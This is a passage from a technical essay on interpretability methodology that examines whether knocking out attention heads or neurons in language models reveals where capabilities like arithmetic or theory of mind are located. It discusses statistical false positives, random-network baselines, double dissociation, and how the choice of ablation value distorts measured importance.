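Supporting components are a problem because the curvature is high wherever the loss is sensitive to a weight, and the loss can be as sensitive to weights that fetch numbers as to weights that add them. If removing a weight does harm, the trained model relies on it for something. Accidental improvements should be rarer than accidental harm, although Nguyen and colleagues did find heads whose removal improves a task.

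The argument has two limits. The approximation holds only close to $\theta$, but an ablation deletes a head's whole output, which is not a small change. The researcher also makes one particular change, and an average over many random changes doesn't determine its effect.

A more important limit is that developers train a model on a mixture of tasks, so the minimum belongs to the mixture. If task $T$ makes up a share $p_T$ of the training data and has its own loss $L_T$, then at the minimum

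$$\sum_T p_T \nabla L_T(\theta) = 0$$

The slopes sum to zero, but the slope for arithmetic alone can be nonzero. When it is, a small enough random change is about as likely to help arithmetic as to hurt it.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Almost all of the changes reduced the accuracy of the small models. In the large models, many of the changes improved accuracy on a given task, and the share that did grew with model size. When they scored 500 changes on seven tasks, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

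The effect also appeared in a small network that continues curves. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already at its best on them, and random changes couldn't improve it. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, some random changes improved its performance on straight lines. This is what we would expect from the equation for the slopes.

Researchers disagree about what these improvements are. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this matched or beat changing all the weights. They suggest that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting among the variants and taking a vote, which would not require a better model near the original weights. Gan and Isola themselves attribute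 part of the gains to better formatting of answers. The claim that breaking a model is easier than improving it is therefore safer for overall loss than for the score on one task.

### Components that pass by luck

Some of the improvements were luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, making 300 random changes and keeping the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions. It then scored those 20 on different questions. On GSM8K, only about a fifth of the 20 on average still beat the original model.

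A search for important components can turn up irrelevant ones by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 heads that don't matter to the task, using a test that an irrelevant head passes 1% of the time. About ten heads will pass. If the researcher reports those ten without mentioning the other 990, each will look like a finding that had only a 1% chance of arising by accident.

Searching also exaggerates effects. If 1,000 damaged models all still have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is scored on its own random set of 100 questions, the lowest score will typically be about 44%, an apparent drop of 16 points. The exaggeration shrinks with larger benchmarks. This kind of luck could not produce the 41-point drop that Bair and colleagues found from removing five heads, but it could easily produce many of the smaller effects in a list of "important" heads.

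The remedy is to choose components on one set of questions and test them on another. Nguyen and colleagues do this when searching for heads whose removal helps. They score every head on a discovery set, keep the best ten, and try all 175 combinations of up to three of those. They fix their choice before scoring it on questions not used in the search. For arithmetic, they used 2,000 questions to choose the heads and 1,000 others to test them. If the ten heads that passed by chance in the earlier example were tested again on new questions, each with the same 1% chance of passing, an average of only 0.1 would pass.

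Random controls test whether losing any few heads would do as much harm. The researcher applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number and kind, as Huang did with 1,000 random sets of five heads. The comparison also needs questions that were not used to select the original heads. Heads chosen for doing the most damage on one set of questions will do more damage than random heads on that set, even if the difference is due to chance.

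In the three-way calculation, a random control mainly helps to estimate the 0.02 chance that removing an irrelevant head causes a collapse. It does little to estimate the 0.9 chance for supporting heads, because most randomly drawn heads are irrelevant. A more demanding control would compare the chosen head with known supporting heads. Testing on held-out questions doesn't address supporting heads either, since a head that fetches numbers will fetch them for new questions too.

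### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods produce false positives like the dead salmon result in neuroimaging. They cite studies in which popular methods, including methods for finding circuits, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the explanations could not have described a learned mechanism.

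Their proposal is to use these networks as a baseline. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model, then repeats it on $B$ copies of the same architecture with randomized weights. If $k$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained model on whatever measure the analysis uses, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often an untrained network would do so well. With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that matches the trained one is enough to lift the result above the usual threshold of 0.05.

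Researchers compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 20 random versions of it. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information from a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did beat the random versions, though by much less than they beat guessing.

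A random-network baseline is less useful for judging a collapse alone. A network with random weights can't solve math problems, so its score can't fall much, and any large collapse in a trained model will exceed that drop. The baseline is better suited to testing explanations based on knockouts. A researcher who claims to have found the circuit for a task can run the same search on random networks and see whether it finds equally convincing circuits there. Méloux and colleagues call correcting such artifacts "a very low bar", and they want researchers to test explanations against meaningful alternatives as well. For a collapse, the most meaningful alternative is that the ablated component only supports the capability.

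### Neurons with one main job

The calculation also depends on its starting point, and some research from late 2026 is relevant to that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as do Tigges and colleagues. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, calling each a "pole". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

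Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different Qwen model. Most neurons there had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some were mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic sampled cases of what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or less.

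If these findings hold up, they weaken the warning from Sharkey and colleagues that a neuron may not be a sensible unit to assign a role to. They don't settle the matter for attention heads, the components removed in most of the knockouts described so far. The roles these neurons play are also small. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. A researcher who tested it only on questions about the Bible might wrongly conclude that it stores biblical knowledge.

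A component with one job could also be a supporting component, since fetching a number is a job. Having one job might even make the specificity test less useful, because removing a supporting neuron that does one narrow thing may spare most other tasks, just as removing a carrier would. If the chance of a specific collapse for supporting components doubled from 0.27 to 0.54, the probability that a component is a carrier, given a specific collapse, would fall from 45% to 31%.

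Not everyone accepts the new picture. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) and plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

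The results of that first study suggest that many neurons matter at once. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

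Both results are evidence against single neurons carrying whole capabilities. For an individual neuron, a starting ratio of one carrier to three supporting components is probably too high. If the ratio is 1 to 30 and the chance that the neuron is irrelevant is still 80%, then after a collapse the probability that it carries the capability is only 3%. If the neuron also passes the specificity and transplant tests, that probability rises to about 37%.

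## Telling damage to one capability from damage to the whole model

With three particular neurons switched off, the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scores zero on mathematics, coding and every other benchmark tried. It also fails to name the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of the neurons off, 46% with two off, and 0.0005% with all three off, which is lower than for some 30,000 other tokens. A researcher who tested only this question might conclude that the three neurons store the fact.

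In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would ruin a model. They added noise to the model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and masked them from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

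In Qwen2.5-72B, masking three of 1.1 billion neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to about 22,000 and reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, consists of four-option science questions, so a model that had lost its scientific knowledge but could still answer would score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers.

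The search also found the same neurons in a given model for any input text longer than ten tokens, whether it was news or biography, English or Chinese. Qin and colleagues conclude that these neurons control core language processing, but the results support only the weaker claim that the model can't process language without them. The neurons could be like G in the invented network, which was necessary for every task but didn't perform any of them.

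Testing neurons one at a time would have missed the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Masking any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5. If the four separate increases added up, masking all four would raise perplexity to about 19.6, but it rose to about 1.6 million. Any method that treats knockout effects as additive could overlook a group like this.

The size of the group varies widely. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search on two models that describe images. Masking five neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B was enough to make it output nothing for pictures of any of ten kinds of object. In InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, the number needed ranged from 1,200 for pictures of cars to 10,600 for trains.

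Lu and colleagues searched LLaVA and InstructBLIP differently, so the neuron counts are weak evidence that LLaVA concentrates its abilities in a few places and InstructBLIP spreads them out. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone, and InstructBLIP's by activity combined with the effect on the loss. They also masked InstructBLIP's neurons 100 at a time. A poor ranking makes a search mask many harmless neurons before it reaches the ones that matter, so each count is only an upper limit on the smallest number needed to cause collapse.

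### Partial damage and theory of mind

A model that outputs nothing is obviously broken, but damage is harder to interpret when the model stays fluent and scores lower on the task of interest.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights behind theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. A typical test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the model must say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

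They ranked the weights by how sensitive the loss on such stories was to each one, and excluded any that also ranked high on ordinary web text. They then set the remaining top weights, at most five in every 100,000, to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B the average score on the stories fell from 61% to 51%, while perplexity rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. Changing random weights had no effect.

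Wu and colleagues found that the damage extended beyond theory of mind. The altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on the academic exam MMLU. The cause seems to be in how the models keep track of position. Most current models encode word order by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare, and the angle depends on each token's position. The altered weights disturbed the most active parts of those vectors, as well as "attention sinks", the tendency of many heads to put most of their attention on the first token. In Jamba, which doesn't use these rotations, no small set of weights did much harm to theory of mind when altered.

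A story about who saw what is hard to follow without keeping track of position, and so is any long passage. The benchmark contains its own check on this, because it includes control stories in which the character isn't deceived. If the weights were specialized for reasoning about false beliefs, the false-belief stories should suffer most. The scores for the popcorn type of story, in percent, were:

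| Story | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The label is false | 66.0, 32.0 | 68.5, 67.0 |
| The label is correct | 83.5, 82.5 | 80.5, 64.5 |
| The character knows the contents | 94.5, 81.5 | 94.5, 69.0 |
| The container is open | 42.0, 50.0 | 40.5, 33.0 |

Llama-3-8B shows the pattern that specialized weights would produce, but in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the false-belief score barely moved and the control scores fell instead. Wu and colleagues also tried weight sets of various sizes and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind performance most, which favors large drops. It is fair to call these weights "sensitive to theory of mind", but the evidence that they are specialized for it is poor.

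The study also shows that perplexity is not a sufficient control. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from the few words before them, so a model can lose some of its ability to use a long passage with little change in perplexity.

### The best case for localized heads

The math heads that Bair and colleagues found are much better candidates. Across six models, removing the top five heads lowered GSM8K scores by between 23 and 61 points, but lowered the average on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points.

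Drops in raw points can understate damage on multiple-choice benchmarks, because scores can't fall much below the level of guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, guessing would average about 31% on the general benchmarks, and the intact model averaged about 72%. Removing the math heads erased about 2.5% of the gap between those two scores, compared with 52% of the model's GSM8K score, so the math loss is still much larger after correcting for guessing.

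The transfer from GSM8K to plain arithmetic also works in reverse. Ablating five heads chosen on the arithmetic test lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points and the general benchmarks by 0.2. Two of the five were also among the heads chosen on GSM8K.

The regression that Bair and colleagues fit to their random knockouts is called the Lasso. For $n$ runs of the benchmark, let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 otherwise, and let $x_j$ be the change in accuracy from losing head $j$. The estimate is

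$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The squared term is small when the estimated effects reproduce the measured accuracies. The term with $\lambda$ adds up the absolute sizes of the effects, and penalizing that sum makes most of them exactly zero. The penalty is essential because 100 runs can't determine 1,024 separate effects. The method therefore assumes that only a few heads matter, and can't be used to show it.

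In the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B, each run switched off about 20 heads, so each head was off in only about two of the 100 runs. With so little data, the search can reliably detect only strong effects. On average, it recovered a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues tested every head separately. Every search method they listed found the same two heads, and removing those two causes most of the damage. The other three vary by method. Bair and colleagues acknowledge this and say they remove five heads to allow for noise.

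Of the six models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost the most on GSM8K, but this result is less convincing than the one in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its five math heads lowered its GSM8K score by 60.5 points, from about 83% to 22%, and the general benchmarks by about 1 point. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where most of the universal heads were also found, and one of those four is also among the top five heads for rhyming. Bair and colleagues don't report the plain arithmetic test for the Qwen models, which would help show whether the heads are needed for arithmetic itself. In the smallest Llama model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered that score from 33% to 10% but lowered plain arithmetic only from 52% to 50%, so those heads may help the model read word problems or write out the steps.

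### How the comparison tasks decide the verdict

Whether a head counts as universal or specific depends on which other tasks the researcher tests. Four heads from the study show how much, with changes in percentage points:

| Head removed | Large losses | Small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1, head 31 | Arithmetic −85, HellaSwag −48, ARC −33 | MMLU −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, layer 0, head 27 | Coding −45, mathematics −20 | General benchmarks −1.9 |
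| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 0, head 14 | MMLU −37, WMDP biology −41 | ARC +0.4, MBPP −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 0, head 23 | HellaSwag −38, MBPP −35 | MMLU −0.3, HumanEval −3.7 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, ARC consists of school science questions, and MBPP and HumanEval are coding tests. A researcher who compared arithmetic only with MMLU would call the first of these heads a math head. Bair and colleagues class it as universal because it appeared in searches for several different tasks.

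Removing the Qwen-2.5-14B head seriously harms both coding and mathematics but barely changes scores on the general benchmarks, so those benchmarks can miss damage to a second capability. They are also the main comparison for the math heads, and Bair and colleagues don't report how removing those heads affects coding, swearing or rhyming. Some of the math heads could therefore serve coding as well. In addition, all four general benchmarks ask the model to choose among given answers, while GSM8K requires a long written solution, so a lower GSM8K score could reflect damage to the model's ability to write long solutions. The separate arithmetic test makes this less likely for Llama-3.1-8B, because the model's score collapsed there too, even though the test doesn't require a long solution.

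Bair and colleagues suggest that the head whose removal drops WMDP and MMLU scores to chance serves multiple-choice knowledge questions, but ARC also consists of such questions and its score didn't fall. One possible reason is that standard versions of MMLU and WMDP score the model on the letter of the right option, while standard versions of ARC compare the probabilities of the written-out answers. If so, the head may help the model match an answer to its letter, and the drop in scores is even weaker evidence of what the model knows.

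Bair and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the model failed when it kept the task-specific heads and lost most of the others. This failure is weak evidence about the task-specific heads, because a model without most of its heads can barely produce text, and almost any small set of heads would fail. A more informative test would keep the universal heads as well, and compare adding the math heads with adding the same number of random ones.

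### The site of arithmetic or its input

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of the two main math heads attends to one of the numbers in a sum. Bair and colleagues present the match with this earlier finding as a sign that their method finds meaningful components. The method does find such components, but the heads play a modest role in the earlier study's account.

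Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B bare arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts affected the answer. A few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from either a number or the operator to the final position, where the model produces its answer. The MLPs in the middle and later layers had a larger effect. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal values, and these succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onward. The two heads that copy the numbers are in layers 15 and 16, so the numbers reach the final position at about the point where the answer begins to form.

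Within the MLPs, about 200 neurons in each layer were enough to compute the answers for any one operation. Most of them follow simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. It takes many such rules together to favor 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Knocking out all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 points on average, from about 95%.

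On this account, the two heads are like P in the invented network and the neurons are like the adders. Removing the heads is disastrous because they are few and have no good substitute, while losing some of the neurons that produce the answer does less harm because they are numerous and overlap. A search for the largest collapse therefore tends to find the heads first. Bair and colleagues searched only attention heads in any case, so they could not have found the MLP neurons.

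The question remains open, because GSM8K solutions involve much more than bare sums, and a head that copies a number might also begin to process it. A researcher could test for such processing by patching the output of the second-number head from a run on "500 + 68 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =". The answer should still be 158 if the head carries only the number 68, but should change if it carries part of the calculation.

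### Double dissociation and its counterexamples

Llama-3.2-3B shows a double dissociation between two tests that doesn't extend to the capabilities they are supposed to measure. Removing head 14 in layer 0 lowers MMLU from 60% to 24% and hardly affects MBPP. Removing head 23 in the same layer lowers MBPP from 46% to 11% and hardly affects MMLU. By the usual reasoning in neuropsychology, this would mean that academic knowledge and coding depend on separate parts of the model. But removing the first head doesn't affect the science questions in ARC, and removing the second lowers HumanEval, the other coding test, by only 4 points.

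Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 for a test meant to rule out the possibility that one task is simply more easily disrupted than another. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, explains why even this test requires care. Suppose one system handles two tasks. Moderate damage reduces performance to 95% on task I and 60% on task II, and severe damage reduces it to 10% and 30%. The moderately damaged patient does better on task I than on task II, and the severely damaged patient does the reverse, so they seem to dissociate even though they differ only in the amount of damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients on each task and require each patient to do better than the other on one of them. The moderately damaged patient in this example does better on both, so the results don't meet that requirement.

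The two Llama heads pass Shallice's test. The model without head 23 does far better than the model without head 14 on MMLU, and far worse on MBPP. A difference in the amount of damage can't explain both results, so the heads contribute differently, but it doesn't follow that one contributes knowledge and the other coding.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules, and Davies argues that researchers never needed it to. Critics who show that the inference is logically invalid are attacking a rule that few neuropsychologists hold. Neuropsychologists instead infer the best explanation of the evidence, as scientists do in other fields. A double dissociation supports two modules over one if it is more likely with two, though other evidence can outweigh that support.

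That is a good defense of the method, but it makes the conclusion depend on which other explanations the researcher has considered. Studies of artificial networks have added several. In the 1990s David Plaut studied a network that turned written words into meanings. Removing a fifth of the connections that carried the first pass through the network impaired its performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refined the result impaired concrete words more, because they have more features of meaning and so relied more on refinement. The double dissociation did reveal two pathways with different functions, but neither was specific to abstract or concrete words, since every connection took part in processing both.

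Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow went further, with a network that had only one pathway and formed plurals and past tenses. They damaged copies of it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. By a strict definition, 126 damaged copies could still handle regular verbs but not irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. The probability that two copies drawn at random would form a double dissociation is therefore

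$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

Davies uses this figure to argue that a double dissociation could still be strong evidence against a single pathway, if damage to a two-pathway network produced double dissociations more often.

That is reasonable for two patients who happen to arrive at a clinic, but interpretability researchers can damage a model thousands of times and search the results. The 13,720 copies form about 94 million pairs, and 126 of those pairs are double dissociations. Someone who searched every pair would be certain to find one, even though the network has a single pathway. Reporting how often each pattern occurs is more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that two separate pathways should produce the two patterns in more equal numbers than 126 to 1.

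The simulated chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* also has double dissociations. Of its 3,510 transistors, 385 were needed for only one or two of the three games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and one needed only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation, presumably because each is part of a simple operation that one game happens to use and the other doesn't.

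Jonas and Kording blame the choice of tasks. A game uses so many operations at once that its failure doesn't reveal which one the transistor performs. They suggest that they would have learned more from knockouts if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. GSM8K resembles a game, since each problem requires reading, planning, arithmetic and writing.

### Controls for specificity

To show that a knockout damages arithmetic in particular, researchers need comparison tasks that require everything arithmetic does except the calculation. General benchmarks have too little in common with arithmetic, so for "226 − 68 =" it would be better to have the model repeat the second number or say which number is larger. If removing a head ruins the repetition as well as the subtraction, the head probably fetches the number. If the model can still repeat the number but can't subtract it, there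 is much stronger evidence that the head does the calculation.

Tests should also vary the answer format. If an ablation damages arithmetic, the model should do worse whether it writes out a solution, gives only a number, picks a multiple-choice option or judges whether a given answer is right. If removing a head hurts performance in only one of these formats, the head is more likely to be involved in producing that format than in arithmetic.

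Researchers should also remove each set of heads they find and test the damaged model on every task, including the tasks used to find the other sets. Bair and colleagues would measure how removing the math heads affects coding, how removing the coding heads affects math, and likewise for swearing and rhyming. Reporting all the results prevents anyone from selecting a favorable pair of tasks afterwards. Heads found for another task are also a more demanding control than random heads, because they are known to matter to the model.

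General damage needs its own tests. Perplexity would have exposed the collapse in Qin and colleagues' models, but it barely changed with the damage to theory of mind, which a test of copying a long passage did reveal. Researchers should also read the damaged model's output. Without one of its universal heads, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP question with the same function for finding prime numbers. An accuracy score counts both failures as wrong answers, just as it would count a mistake in addition.

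## Damage caused by the way a component is ablated

A knockout can harm arithmetic and spare every comparison task even when the harm comes from the value that the researcher puts in the component's place. The later layers of a transformer always receive some value from each component, even if that value is zero. Suppose a heating system treats a missing signal from its temperature sensor as a reading of 0°C. If someone disconnects the sensor, the boiler runs nonstop and the house overheats. Most of the trouble comes from the false reading rather than the lost information, because a boiler with no reading could run at its average rate and keep the house tolerable.

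### Four replacement values

Let $C(x)$ be a component's normal output on input $x$, and let $a$ be the value that replaces it in the altered model $M[C \to a]$. Researchers mostly choose $a$ in one of four ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:} \quad & a = 0 \\
\text{mean:} \quad & a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[C(x')] \\
\text{resample:} \quad & a = C(x'), \text{ with } x' \text{ drawn at random} \\
\text{optimal:} \quad & a = \arg\min_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M[C \to a'](x),\, M(x)\big)
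\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x'$ is another input from the same task, and $L$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. The optimal value is the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced it, and they measure a component's importance by the "ablation loss gap":

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M[C \to a](x),\, M(x)\big)$$

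A hypothetical attention head shows how much the choice of ablation method matters. Suppose it outputs a single number, 8, 9 or 13 with equal probability, and the loss is the distance between the number the later layers receive and the one they would have received without the ablation.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10.0 |
| Mean | 10 | 2.0 |
| Resample | 8, 9 or 13 at random | 2.2 |
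| Optimal | 9 | 1.7 |

None of the replacements depends on the input, so all four remove the same information. Yet the head looks six times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. If the head's output were always 10, it would carry no information about the input, but zero ablation would still give it an importance of 10, while the other three methods would give it zero.

### Lost information and misleading input

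Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the inserted value "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one input as if it were another. It can also give the later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

A classifier might use one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

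Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, the gap is the average of the gaps that the drawn values would each produce as constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the input, any excess over its gap must come from the inserted value. There is no formula for the best constant in a real model, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

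The comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". This task is called indirect object identification. One method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The comparison covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, ablated one at a time.

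| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage under zero ablation came from inserting a zero, and about two-thirds of the damage under mean ablation came from inserting the mean. The rank correlations show that the choice of ablation method also changes which components look most important.

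Bair and colleagues, who found math heads with zero ablation, tested a different model and measured accuracy, so Li and Janson's percentages don't transfer directly to those heads. Zeroing random heads did far less harm in Bair and colleagues' study, so inserting zeros isn't generally ruinous. If the zeros themselves caused the damage, zeroing the math heads would have had to disrupt the model mainly in math. But the math heads may have larger average outputs than random heads, which would make zeroing them more disruptive. Repeating the ablation with each head's output set to its mean instead of zero would be an easy check.

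The inserted value can affect how localized a fact appears to be. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five neighboring attention layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. When they hid the subject by adding random noise, as earlier researchers had done, the best group of layers at the end of the prompt restored 20.2%, and groups in the middle of the network averaged 7.0%. When they hid it with an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. Recall therefore seemed to be concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise.

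Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation also has limits. Some components may always send a strong signal to later layers, so replacing their output with any constant would distort the later layers' computation to some extent. A constant chosen to minimize damage may also activate a mechanism that the intact model didn't use. The optimal gap could therefore overstate the effect of the lost information or understate the component's normal role.

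Developers can also make zero a more neutral value by training the network with dropout, which switches off random parts so that the rest learn to work when some values are zero. But this produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to understand. It also tends to make the network spread each computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to localize.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

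Activation patching inserts a value as well, and Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, uses simple algebra to show how it can disagree with ablation about the same component. Suppose a network chooses between answers A and B according to whether a score is positive or negative, and the score is a sum:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

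Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of component $i$, $\beta_i$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the score, and $s_0(x)$ is everything else. Take one input, $x_A$, whose right answer is A and another, $x_B$, whose right answer is B. Patching component $i$ from $x_A$ into $x_B$ changes the score on $x_B$ by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$$

while ablating it changes that score by

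$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching measures the difference between two activations, and ablation measures the level of one. Neither quantity puts a limit on the other.

Suppose a component's activation is 10 on $x_A$ and 9 on $x_B$, with $\beta = 1$. Patching it changes the score by 1. Ablating it to zero lowers the score by 10 on $x_A$ and by 9 on $x_B$. If the original scores were +5 and −5, they become −5 and −14, so the network now answers B to both. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of input, accuracy would fall from 100% to chance, 50%, even though the component supplied only 1 of the 10 points that separated the two inputs. Replacing its activation with the mean, 9.5, would give scores of 4.5 and −4.5, and both answers would still be right.

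Ablation can also make a component look less important than patching does. Suppose two components each have an activation of 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and the score is their sum, which is 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$. Patching either component into $x_B$ raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Zero-ablating either one raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same even if the other component doesn't change its behavior to compensate.

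### Collapse onto one answer

Deleting several components can leave a network giving the same answer to every input. Khemais worked out when this happens in the additive model. Let $q(x)$ be what the deleted components contributed to the score on input $x$. The new scores on $x_A$ and $x_B$ both equal the midpoint of the two old scores if and only if the deleted contributions cancel across the pair, so that $q(x_A) + q(x_B) = 0$, and the rest of the network contributes equally to both inputs.

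Suppose the original scores are +6 and −4, and the deleted components contributed +5 and −5. Deleting them makes both scores +1, so the network always answers A. It answers A instead of B only because the original score on $x_A$ was further from zero than the other score, so the fixed answer isn't evidence that the deleted components computed when to answer B.

Now suppose the researcher deletes a larger set that contributed +7 and −3. Both scores become −1, so the network always answers B. The remaining parts still contribute equally to both scores, but the deleted contributions no longer cancel, so deleting more has reversed the direction of the collapse.

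Khemais found a reversal like this in one of five small transformers. Each prompt listed three pairs of symbols, followed by a marker and one more symbol. With one marker, the network had to look up the last symbol's partner. With the other, it had to decode the last symbol with a fixed substitution before looking up the partner. The ablations removed the directions in a component's output that differed between the two kinds of prompt.

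When Khemais ablated one head, the network still answered 96% of coded prompts correctly, but on 93% of plain prompts it decoded symbols that weren't in code. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network answered nearly all plain prompts correctly but took coded symbols at face value 98% of the time. A researcher might conclude from the first experiment alone that the head prevents decoding, or from the second alone that the head and the MLP do the decoding.

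Patching and ablation also gave different results in practice. In one network, patching a single MLP changed the answer 85% of the time, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct. Almost all the errors came from reading a coded symbol literally, so the network could still look up partners. This ablation was informative because Khemais recorded which wrong answers the network gave as well as how many.

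The algebra assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. This is false in a transformer, because later parts respond to the deletion. Khemais measured the resulting error in the predicted scores. Across 14 ablations, the additive model predicted the damaged network's answers well when the error was small and badly when it was large, and no ablation produced an error in between, which at first suggested a clear threshold.

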